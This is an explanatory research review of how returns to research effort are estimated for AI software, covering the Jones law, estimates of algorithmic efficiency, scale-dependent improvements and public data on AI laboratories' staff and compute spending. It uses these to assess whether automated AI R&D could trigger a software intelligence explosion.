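# Software Research and Development as a Proxy for Frontier AI Research: What Data Exist and Why AI Returns Are Hard to Measure Directly

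## What are returns to research effort, and why do AI forecasts need them?

In the economics of innovation, returns to research effort describe how much a technology improves as people put more resources into improving it. Economists express them as a single number, r, which is how many times the technology's performance doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. If r is 2, doubling research input eventually doubles performance twice, a fourfold gain, and if r is 0.5, it produces half a doubling, a gain of about 41 per cent. Research input is whatever produces the progress, whether researchers, money or computing power.

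Forecasters of AI need to estimate returns to research effort, r, because AI can work on its own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the companies that train the most capable models. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If AI takes over the rest, each improvement in AI will add to the effort behind the next one, but improvements also tend to get harder to find. Forecasters who agree on when AI will be able to do all of this research can still disagree completely about what happens afterwards, and much of that disagreement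 is about the value of r. The case for a sharp acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, depends on the feedback from automated research being stronger than diminishing returns.

Most of this literature concerns software. AI can also help design better chips, but manufacturing and construction take years before a new chip can be used for research, while a company can use a better model almost at once. Analysts therefore ask whether software improvements alone, with the stock of hardware roughly constant, could make AI progress accelerate. They call that outcome a software intelligence explosion.

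### Software efficiency

Suppose a haulage firm plans its delivery routes with a program that took eight hours to find a good plan in 2020. By 2024 programmers have improved it, and it finds an equally good plan on the same computer in one hour. Its software efficiency has risen eightfold, or three doublings. Software efficiency is the computation needed for a result at a starting date divided by the computation needed for the same result now. Faster chips do not raise it, because it compares amounts of computation, not hours on the latest computer.

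Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measure efficiency gains in ordinary software. For Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, they measure how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. AI software has at least two kinds of efficiency. Training efficiency depends on how much computation it takes to build a model of a given capability, and inference efficiency depends on how much it takes to run one. A laboratory can improve either without improving the other to the same degree.

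Efficiency is a multiple, which suits the equation below because the equation describes proportional growth. Erdil and colleagues say that output should be measured on a scale that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. Chess ratings are harder to fit to this rule because they are measured in points that add up, so Erdil and colleagues treat a fixed gain in points as multiplying efficiency by a fixed factor.

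### The Jones law

The equation that connects efficiency to research comes from the economist Charles Jones, and it has the form

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of the technology, here software efficiency. The term dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, and dividing it by A gives the growth rate. I is research input at a given time. The constant θ (theta) scales the growth rate and makes the units consistent.

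The exponent λ (lambda) determines how the rate of progress scales with research input. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. If β is 1, a team's growth rate halves once it has doubled the efficiency of its program. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the economists' nicknames "stepping on toes" for a λ below 1 and "fishing out" for a β above 0.

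When β is between 0 and 1, a higher A raises the absolute gain that a given team achieves per unit of time, because old ideas help in finding new ones, but it lowers the percentage gain, which is the growth rate of A. Multiplying both sides of the law by A gives the absolute gain per unit of time, θ A^(1−β) I^λ. With β at 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles the team's absolute gain and halves its percentage gain.

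Jones was modelling whole economies. In the growth models of the time, β was in effect zero, so the growth rate was proportional to the number of researchers. Growth should therefore have sped up as the number of researchers rose, but in the industrialised economies of the twentieth century it did not. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed the model to fit that record. Jones (1998) later explained in *Growth* that once progress gets harder as ideas accumulate, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows rather than on its size. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied the approach to particular industries and products, including computer chips, where each doubling of density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They called the ratio λ/β "returns to research effort". Erdil,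 Besiroglu and Ho then applied the same law to software at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

### From the law to a growth-rate ratio

To see why the ratio r = λ/β deserves a name of its own, suppose A and I have both grown exponentially for a long time. The growth rate of A is then constant, so the left-hand side of the law is constant, and A^(−β) I^λ on the right must be constant too. Its natural logarithm, λ ln I − β ln A, does not change over time either. The rate of change of ln I is the growth rate of I, and likewise for A, which gives

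λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

and, after rearranging,

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I).

The simplest estimate of r is the growth-rate ratio, which divides the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of research effort. If the efficiency of some kind of software triples every year while the number of people working on it doubles, the growth rates in natural logarithms are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 2 = 0.69, so r is about 1.6. Dividing the yearly percentage increases instead, 200 by 100, would incorrectly give 2. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling of the workforce went with about 1.6 doublings of efficiency.

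Erdil and colleagues show that when input and output both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, however many years they cover. In the example, a λ of 1.6 with a β of 1 fits as well as a λ of 0.8 with a β of 0.5.

The ratio can also be badly wrong when growth is not steady. Suppose a team of constant size keeps improving its program. Its input growth is zero, so the growth-rate ratio is infinite, although r may be quite modest. Under the Jones law with a positive β, the team keeps making progress, but at a falling percentage rate. Here r measures the difference a larger team would make. With constant input, A^β rises linearly over time, with a slope proportional to I^λ. If the team had been twice as large throughout, A^β would in the long run be 2^λ times higher, and A would be 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, times higher. One doubling of input therefore gives r doublings of output,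 as in the definition. Real records often lie between constant input and steady exponential growth. In the Stockfish record, the growth-rate ratio is about three times the value of r that Erdil and colleagues get from fitting the law to the full series.

### When AI does the research

r has a threshold only when the technology supplies its own researchers. Rearranging the growth-rate ratio shows that long-run growth in efficiency equals r times the growth of research input. When people supply the research, an r of 0.5 therefore gives steady progress as long as research input keeps growing steadily.

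Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* contains the standard version of the argument. Imagine that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the stock of computing hardware, c, stays constant. Let A be inference efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research input is I = cA. Putting this into the Jones law gives

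growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β).

Since θ and c are constants, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, every gain lowers the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty, and growth stays exponential. Epoch AI calls the acceleration "foom" and the slowdown "fizzle", labels it credits to Ajeya Cotra.

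Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the doubling times for three values of r, assuming that β = 1 (so λ = r) and that the first doubling takes twelve months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 13.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 12 | 5.2 |
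| Fifth | 20.9 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Sixth | 24.0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Total time for a 64-fold gain | 105 months | 72 months | 40 months |

In the left column, where r is 0.8, efficiency still grows 64-fold in under nine years, and in the long run it rises roughly as the fifth power of elapsed time. "Fizzle" is a strong word for this, since growth continues but falls further and further behind an exponential. In the right column, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into about 50 months. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

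Whether progress accelerates depends on r alone, but how sharply depends on the gap between λ and β. A λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 also give an r of 1.4, but each doubling then takes 87 per cent as long as the last, compared with 76 per cent in the table. The table's λ of 1.4 is also high, since the stepping-on-toes effect should keep λ at or below 1. If λ is at most 1 and r is 1.4, each doubling takes at least 82 per cent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues use values close to the table's, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged over three subfields of AI research. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, they find that the growth rate rises tenfold within about 17 months.

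The symbol r does not mean the same thing in every paper. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the power of A that determines the absolute gain dA/dt. This exponent and the ratio λ/β both cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they generally differ. For example, when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

The threshold of 1 also assumes constant hardware. If the stock of chips doubles every year while AI does all the research, the same algebra with an r of 0.8 shows efficiency eventually settling at four doublings a year, because growing hardware and growing efficiency both add researchers. Erdil and colleagues model a whole economy that reinvests its output in capital and uses that capital for research. In their model, growth runs away if r plus α exceeds 1, where α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is one third, an r above two thirds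 is enough. An estimate slightly below 1 is therefore evidence against a software intelligence explosion, but it is much weaker evidence about AI progress in a world that keeps building data centres.

### What the simple version leaves out

Deriving the threshold from the Jones law assumes that cognitive work is the only input to research. But AI researchers also use computing power to test ideas, and with constant hardware that supply does not grow with the number of automated researchers. By one calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, treating compute as a second input cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

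Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text and other data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, however, AI systems can already learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. The model also assumes that AI performs every research task. If some tasks still need people, research input no longer rises in proportion to A, and those tasks may eventually limit the rate of progress.

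The derivation also leaves out the quality of researchers, an omission that may work in the other direction. It assumes that doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers without making each one better. When A stands for training efficiency, however, raising it produces more capable systems. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that capability converts into an effective number of researchers at a constant rate, which they call potentially questionable. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional researcher, in which case gains in capability would add more to research input than the simple model allows.

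The equation also treats the feedback as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a model before the model can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time, and proves that efficiency cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. But the sixth doubling in the right-hand column of the table takes three months, and Chan and colleagues note that a single large training run can already take that long or longer. Improving an existing model after its main training would shorten the loop, as would training with less compute, though nobody knows by how much.

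Finally, r need not stay constant. Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually fall below 1, since any given result needs some minimum of computation and physics limits what a chip can do. This rules out the infinity in the equation, which Ord doubts anyone in the field believes in, but still allows a long period of acceleration first. A hyperbolic curve could describe most of the growth in efficiency if the limit is many orders of magnitude above the present level. If the limit is only a few doublings away, the values in the table's columns would hardly have time to diverge.

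## Why is frontier AI progress hard to express as one number?

Calculating the growth-rate ratio requires a figure for how fast the efficiency of AI software has grown. Nobody observes that figure, so analysts infer it from each model's training compute, capability and release date. Anson Ho gives a simple example in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a language model from 2025, took about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. MMLU scores also rose with compute across OpenAI's other models, and from that relationship one can work out how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. This gives a gain in training efficiency of roughly 2 to 5 times a year.

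The calculation relies on a model that does not exist, because nobody used GPT-3's methods at the larger scale. Every estimate from historical records has this weakness.

### Two ways to infer the pace

One way to measure AI progress is to track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as that level. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

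Analysts who use test scores instead of loss sort models into narrow bands of capability and fit a line through the most compute-efficient models in each band. They have to assume that the models in a band are equally capable and that the compute figures are right. A band often holds only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute efficiency kept improving five-fold every month, it would improve 5^12-fold in a year, or about 244 million-fold. Ho treats such results as outliers and uses the median across bands.

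The alternative is to fit one statistical model to all the data at once. In its simplest form it is

S = a + b ln C + c t

where S is a model's capability score, C its training compute and t its release date in years. If S stays fixed while t rises by one year, ln C has to fall by c/b, so training efficiency grows by a factor of e^(c/b) a year. This method uses every model in the dataset, but the analyst has to choose the form of the equation. The version above assumes that software improves at a steady exponential rate and that all laboratories have equally good software on any given date. Ho, who made the same assumption in earlier work, calls it clearly false.

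The error can go in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to compute and underestimates the pace of software progress. If models trained with little compute enter the dataset mainly when they are unusually efficient, the fit overestimates that pace. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of Ho's published estimate.

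*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the estimate that most forecasts start from. It analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. The 90 per cent interval for the halving time is about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 64 and 1.5 times a year.

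Later estimates use broader measures of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they find that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at about the same rate in both. They use this relationship to separate software's contribution from that of compute, and estimate software's contribution at about 3.5 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many tests into one capability scale. Their main method puts software's contribution at 6 times a year, and two other methods give 10 and 20.

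The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds progress of 16× to 60× per year. In 2026, Ho weighed all these estimates and gave a best guess of 10× per year, though he said it might change from day to day.

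The last column gives each central estimate in doublings a year, the unit that matters for r. The intervals come from Epoch AI's review.

| Estimate | What it covers | Times a year | Interval | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 1.6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3 to 3.5 | 2 to 40 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 | 2.6 |
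| MIRI | Mostly pretraining | 16 (overall guess 20) | 2 to 200 | 4.0 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 3.3 |

### What the spread does to r

If the series for research input stays the same, raising the growth rate from 3 times a year to 10 times a year multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. If research input doubles every year, r would rise from 1.6 to 3.3. On the same assumption, Ho's 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times a year would put r between 1.0, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion, and 5.6. Epoch AI's review says that moving from 3 to 10 times a year causes a "several-fold" increase in r, which overstates a roughly twofold increase.

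However, the two figures describe different periods, so they should not share the same input series. The figure of 3 covers 2012 to 2023, while the figure of 10 reflects recent years, when developers put far more work into the later stages of training. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in those years. If research effort has also grown faster, dividing the recent pace by the older growth in effort gives an r that is too high.

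The two figures may also both be right, because they measure different things. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* quotes an informal guess by Ho that progress in loss alone had recently been "somewhat lower than 3x" a year. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can become much more useful without getting much better at that.

### Compute, benchmarks and post-training

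Laboratories no longer routinely publish how much compute they use, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. They ask companies to release the figures, which would directly improve estimates of software progress. Any error in the compute figures causes an error in measured progress. If a new model took half the compute that analysts assume, a measured fivefold gain in a year should have been tenfold, and so short a period includes few other models to average out the error.

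Capability is no easier to measure. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, saturate within a few years or even months. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer shows further improvement. To address this, Ho and colleagues (2025) use a statistical framework to estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a single scale. This lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The common scale helps with saturation, but it cannot correct for developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks. If scores rise faster than usefulness in real work, every estimate in the table is too high. Ho guesses that this effect is modest, because models carry over much of what they learn to other tasks.

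Developers now also get much of their progress from post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Ho and colleagues (2024) deliberately exclude it. The later studies include some of its benefits, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. Epoch AI collects the few separate results that exist. On science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much as they would have from a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Individual techniques from before 2024 were usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in pretraining compute. These are one-off gains, and nobody knows how often new ones arrive. The only annual figure in the collection, 3 times a year, is an informal estimate that Anthropic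 gave without explaining its reasoning.

### Better data and distillation

If training efficiency had improved 10-fold each year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs, and Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in design and training methods alone could account for so large an increase.

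Better training data may be part of the explanation. Analysts usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the name is misleading because much of this improvement comes from better data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they want models to do, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on it.

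*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an experiment published on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, separates the contributions of better data and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published recipe (the design, optimiser and training settings) and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and texts, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have been a poor measure when the training texts differed. At the largest scale, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

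The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.65, far below the usual figure of 3 times a year. Over six years it amounts to about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate factors. The researchers note that their models were too small to benefit from some inventions, and that they left out synthetic data and improvements in how models split text into units. The large share for data may not hold at the frontier either. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

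Distillation also distorts the figures. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model ends up nearly as good for a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model, which makes this look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. The gain is real for a company trying to match an existing model with less compute. But distillation does not let a laboratory go beyond its best existing model with the same compute, which is the kind of progress that a software intelligence explosion would need. Distillation cannot fully explain the high estimates, though, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

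### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. They tested a very small transformer, a type of neural network that nearly all language models have used since soon after its invention in 2017. For each component, they measured how much more compute the model needed with the older version to reach the same loss.

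Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, was worth a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing word order was worth 1.44, and the schedule for adjusting the learning rate made less than 5 per cent difference. The gains also overlapped. Separate tests of four changes implied a combined factor of 3.43, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Testing one part at a time therefore tends to overstate each part's value. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

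They then compared whole designs at different scales. Before the transformer, most language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the loss that a transformer reached with about 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much to match the loss that a transformer reached with 3×10^16 operations. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer was thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the amount of training compute.

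The fitted curves show how quickly the benefit grows. For both designs the loss L follows

L = 1.9 + k C^(−α)

where C is training compute, k is a constant for each design and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If both reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute must rise as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage is the LSTM's compute divided by its own, so it rises as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger.

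Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 2×10^23 operations, their figure for large training runs in 2025. That step alone multiplies the 26-fold advantage by about 450, without any new invention. They put the total gain over the LSTM at 21,400-fold. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 846. Another factor of nearly 10 comes from the 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text, a mistake whose effect grows with scale. Everything else in the study multiplies to about 2.5. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a 6,930-fold gain, or 2.2 times a year, not far below the 2.8 times a year of Ho and colleagues (2024).

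If this is right, better data alone would not give a single number for the pace of software progress, because the answer depends on which older method one uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers that differ only in how much compute each one uses. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but relative to a plainer transformer, every model is twice as efficient, so there is no growth.

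The measured gain also depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the same results that the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold, instead of 21,400-fold, at a constant 10^18 operations. The annual gain would then be 1.9-fold instead of 3.5-fold, which would halve the estimate of r.

In its review, Epoch AI objects to extrapolating so far. No experiment used more than about 10^18 operations, and the LSTMs used fewer than 10^17, so the curves extend at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Scale dependence could weaken or strengthen at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, their total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, around a central estimate of 3,360-fold. They also concede that better LSTM settings might narrow the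 gap, since few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs up.

Other evidence suggests that they understate how much gains depend on scale. They count mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and both found that the gain grew with compute.

The direct measurements are convincing evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute over the range of the experiments. The 21,400 figure is much less certain, and the study omits post-training and includes no experiments on data. Scale dependence also doesn't explain why models improved in 2025, when, according to Ho, training compute grew little. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

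### Training or inference efficiency?

All the estimates so far measure training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli (2026) therefore argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that inference efficiency is the right output to measure. The best evidence he finds comes from a study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The study tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found that inference efficiency rose by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

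This is close to the familiar figure for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both figures alongside a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The similarity is weak confirmation, because one figure concerns the cost of building a model that predicts text well and the other concerns the cost of running a model that answers science questions.

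Training efficiency and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions. A developer who wants a model that takes little compute to run can make it small and train it on far more text than is optimal for the training compute used. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the amount of text at up to 100 times the optimum for frontier models. This choice improves inference efficiency and worsens training efficiency without any new discovery. Reasoning models make the opposite tradeoff, reaching a given score with less training compute but using more compute to answer each question.

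Because the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, Tadepalli combines them with three estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency: about 2.7 times for language models, about 2.5 times for image recognition, and 1.09 times for the part of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study that does not depend on scale. His combined estimate, from October 2026, is 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It is one of the newest estimates and is far below Ho's best guess of 10, but it mixes different quantities, and the 1.09 figure depends on the same long extrapolation as the 21,400-fold total.

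Tadepalli then samples each input to his model at random from its plausible range to see how often a software intelligence explosion follows. The pace of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the samples in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

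## What is known about the research effort inside AI laboratories?

Calculating the growth-rate ratio also requires its denominator, the growth of research input. In Tadepalli's simulation, this growth accounts for only 11 per cent of the uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion. But he measures it by staff numbers alone. His range is 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold growth a year, or 0.64 to 1.15 in natural logarithms. A laboratory's research also needs computing power for experiments, computing power for the models that help with the work, data bought from suppliers, and ideas published by others. Nobody outside the laboratories has a yearly series for all five inputs, and hardly any figures exist for two of them.

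Unless written with "-fold", growth rates in this section are in natural logarithms, the unit needed to calculate r. A rate of 0.7 means doubling every year, and 1.1 means tripling.

### Staff

The best public figures for labour are headcounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use a continuous growth rate of 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year, for OpenAI's headcount since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

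Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a dataset on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, using headcounts from the data company PitchBook. They could not separate researchers and engineers from other staff, such as salespeople and lawyers, so they assume that the proportion has stayed constant. If it has, total headcount grows at the same rate as research staff, even though it overstates their number. The assumption is generous, because these companies grew from research groups into large businesses over the same years. If commercial staff grew faster than research staff, headcounts overstate the growth of research input, and the estimate of r is too low.

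A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a widely used method. Pay could help correct for this, but the data are incomplete. Whitfill and Wu found total staff costs in DeepMind's financial statements for 2014 to 2023 and in OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps from job postings, news reports and websites where employees share their salaries.

### Computing power for experiments

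AI laboratories spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs for their released models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of final runs at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, and at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

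For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimate how many operations each published model took to train, convert that into hours of chip time, and price each hour at $1.50 to $3.00. They then compare the total with the research compute spending each company disclosed for a period one quarter earlier, since the spending comes before the release. A single model can change the result. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and leaving out the Hailuo family cuts the company's share from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent.

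The other 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute, often called "experiments", is everything left after subtracting the final runs. It includes small trials and basic research, but also the generation of synthetic training text and the training of models that OpenAI never released. The 90 per cent is a share of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation than of the cost, because chips used for experiments stand idle more often, either between runs or after a crash.

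The underlying figures for OpenAI are ambiguous too. According to Epoch AI, the press reported the 2024 total as two amounts, $3 billion in "compute to train models" and $1 billion in "research compute amortization", and it is unclear what the division means. Whitfill and Wu took it at face value and set research compute at one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year. On You's estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research compute as on final training, a ratio about 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used for the same company and year.

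This matters less for r if the ratio has been constant, because a constant ratio does not affect a growth rate. But nobody knows whether it has been constant, and You's estimate covers only one year.

Analysts therefore use the growth of total compute. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's annual compute spending, which grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use the world's total AI computing capacity, which had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. New supply has grown more slowly. Computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's spending is still rising fast, and Epoch AI reports that it committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. All these totals include the compute used to serve users.

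### Models' own work, bought data and outside ideas

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running models for research. The one clue they cite is OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less. Omitting such inference from estimates therefore makes little difference for earlier years, but could cause serious error for 2026.

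They also found almost nothing on data purchases, and suggest piecing together partial estimates from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. This gap matters more if better data has contributed more than better recipes, as the small-model experiments on pretraining suggest. When a laboratory buys a better training set, its models reach the same capability with less compute, and that gain is counted in the numerator of r while the purchase is left out of the denominator. If data spending has grown faster than other research spending, the published values of r are too high.

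Leaving out outside ideas probably biases the estimate of r the other way. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, which language models use but which were largely inspired by work on computer vision. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so counting academic research would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. But Ho and Whitfill also note that academic ideas may be less useful to a frontier laboratory, because nobody knows in advance whether they will work with far more compute. It is therefore hard to decide how much weight to give them.

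Spending by companies behind the frontier might show how much outside ideas are worth, since these companies can copy what already works and should need fewer experiments. The relatively high share that MiniMax spends on final training runs fits this, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Epoch AI points out that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training, so they still pay to find out what works even with borrowed ideas.

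### What company filings disclose

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The accounts separate research compute from the compute used to serve users, a split that outsiders usually have to guess. Epoch AI compares these accounts with press reports of Anthropic's finances.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
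|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | (in the row above) | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Even these accounts need care. Z.ai's figure covers only fees paid to outside computing services, so it leaves out research on the company's own machines. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give $141 million for the four quarters ending in September 2025, slightly less than the table gives for the last three of those quarters alone. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same costs. For Z.ai, Denain and Wu give $216 million for the year to June 2025. Subtracting the table's $183 million for the first half of 2025 leaves $33 million for the second half of 2024, which would mean that spending rose more than fivefold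 between the two halves. A young company may well grow that fast, but the growth-rate ratio assumes steady growth.

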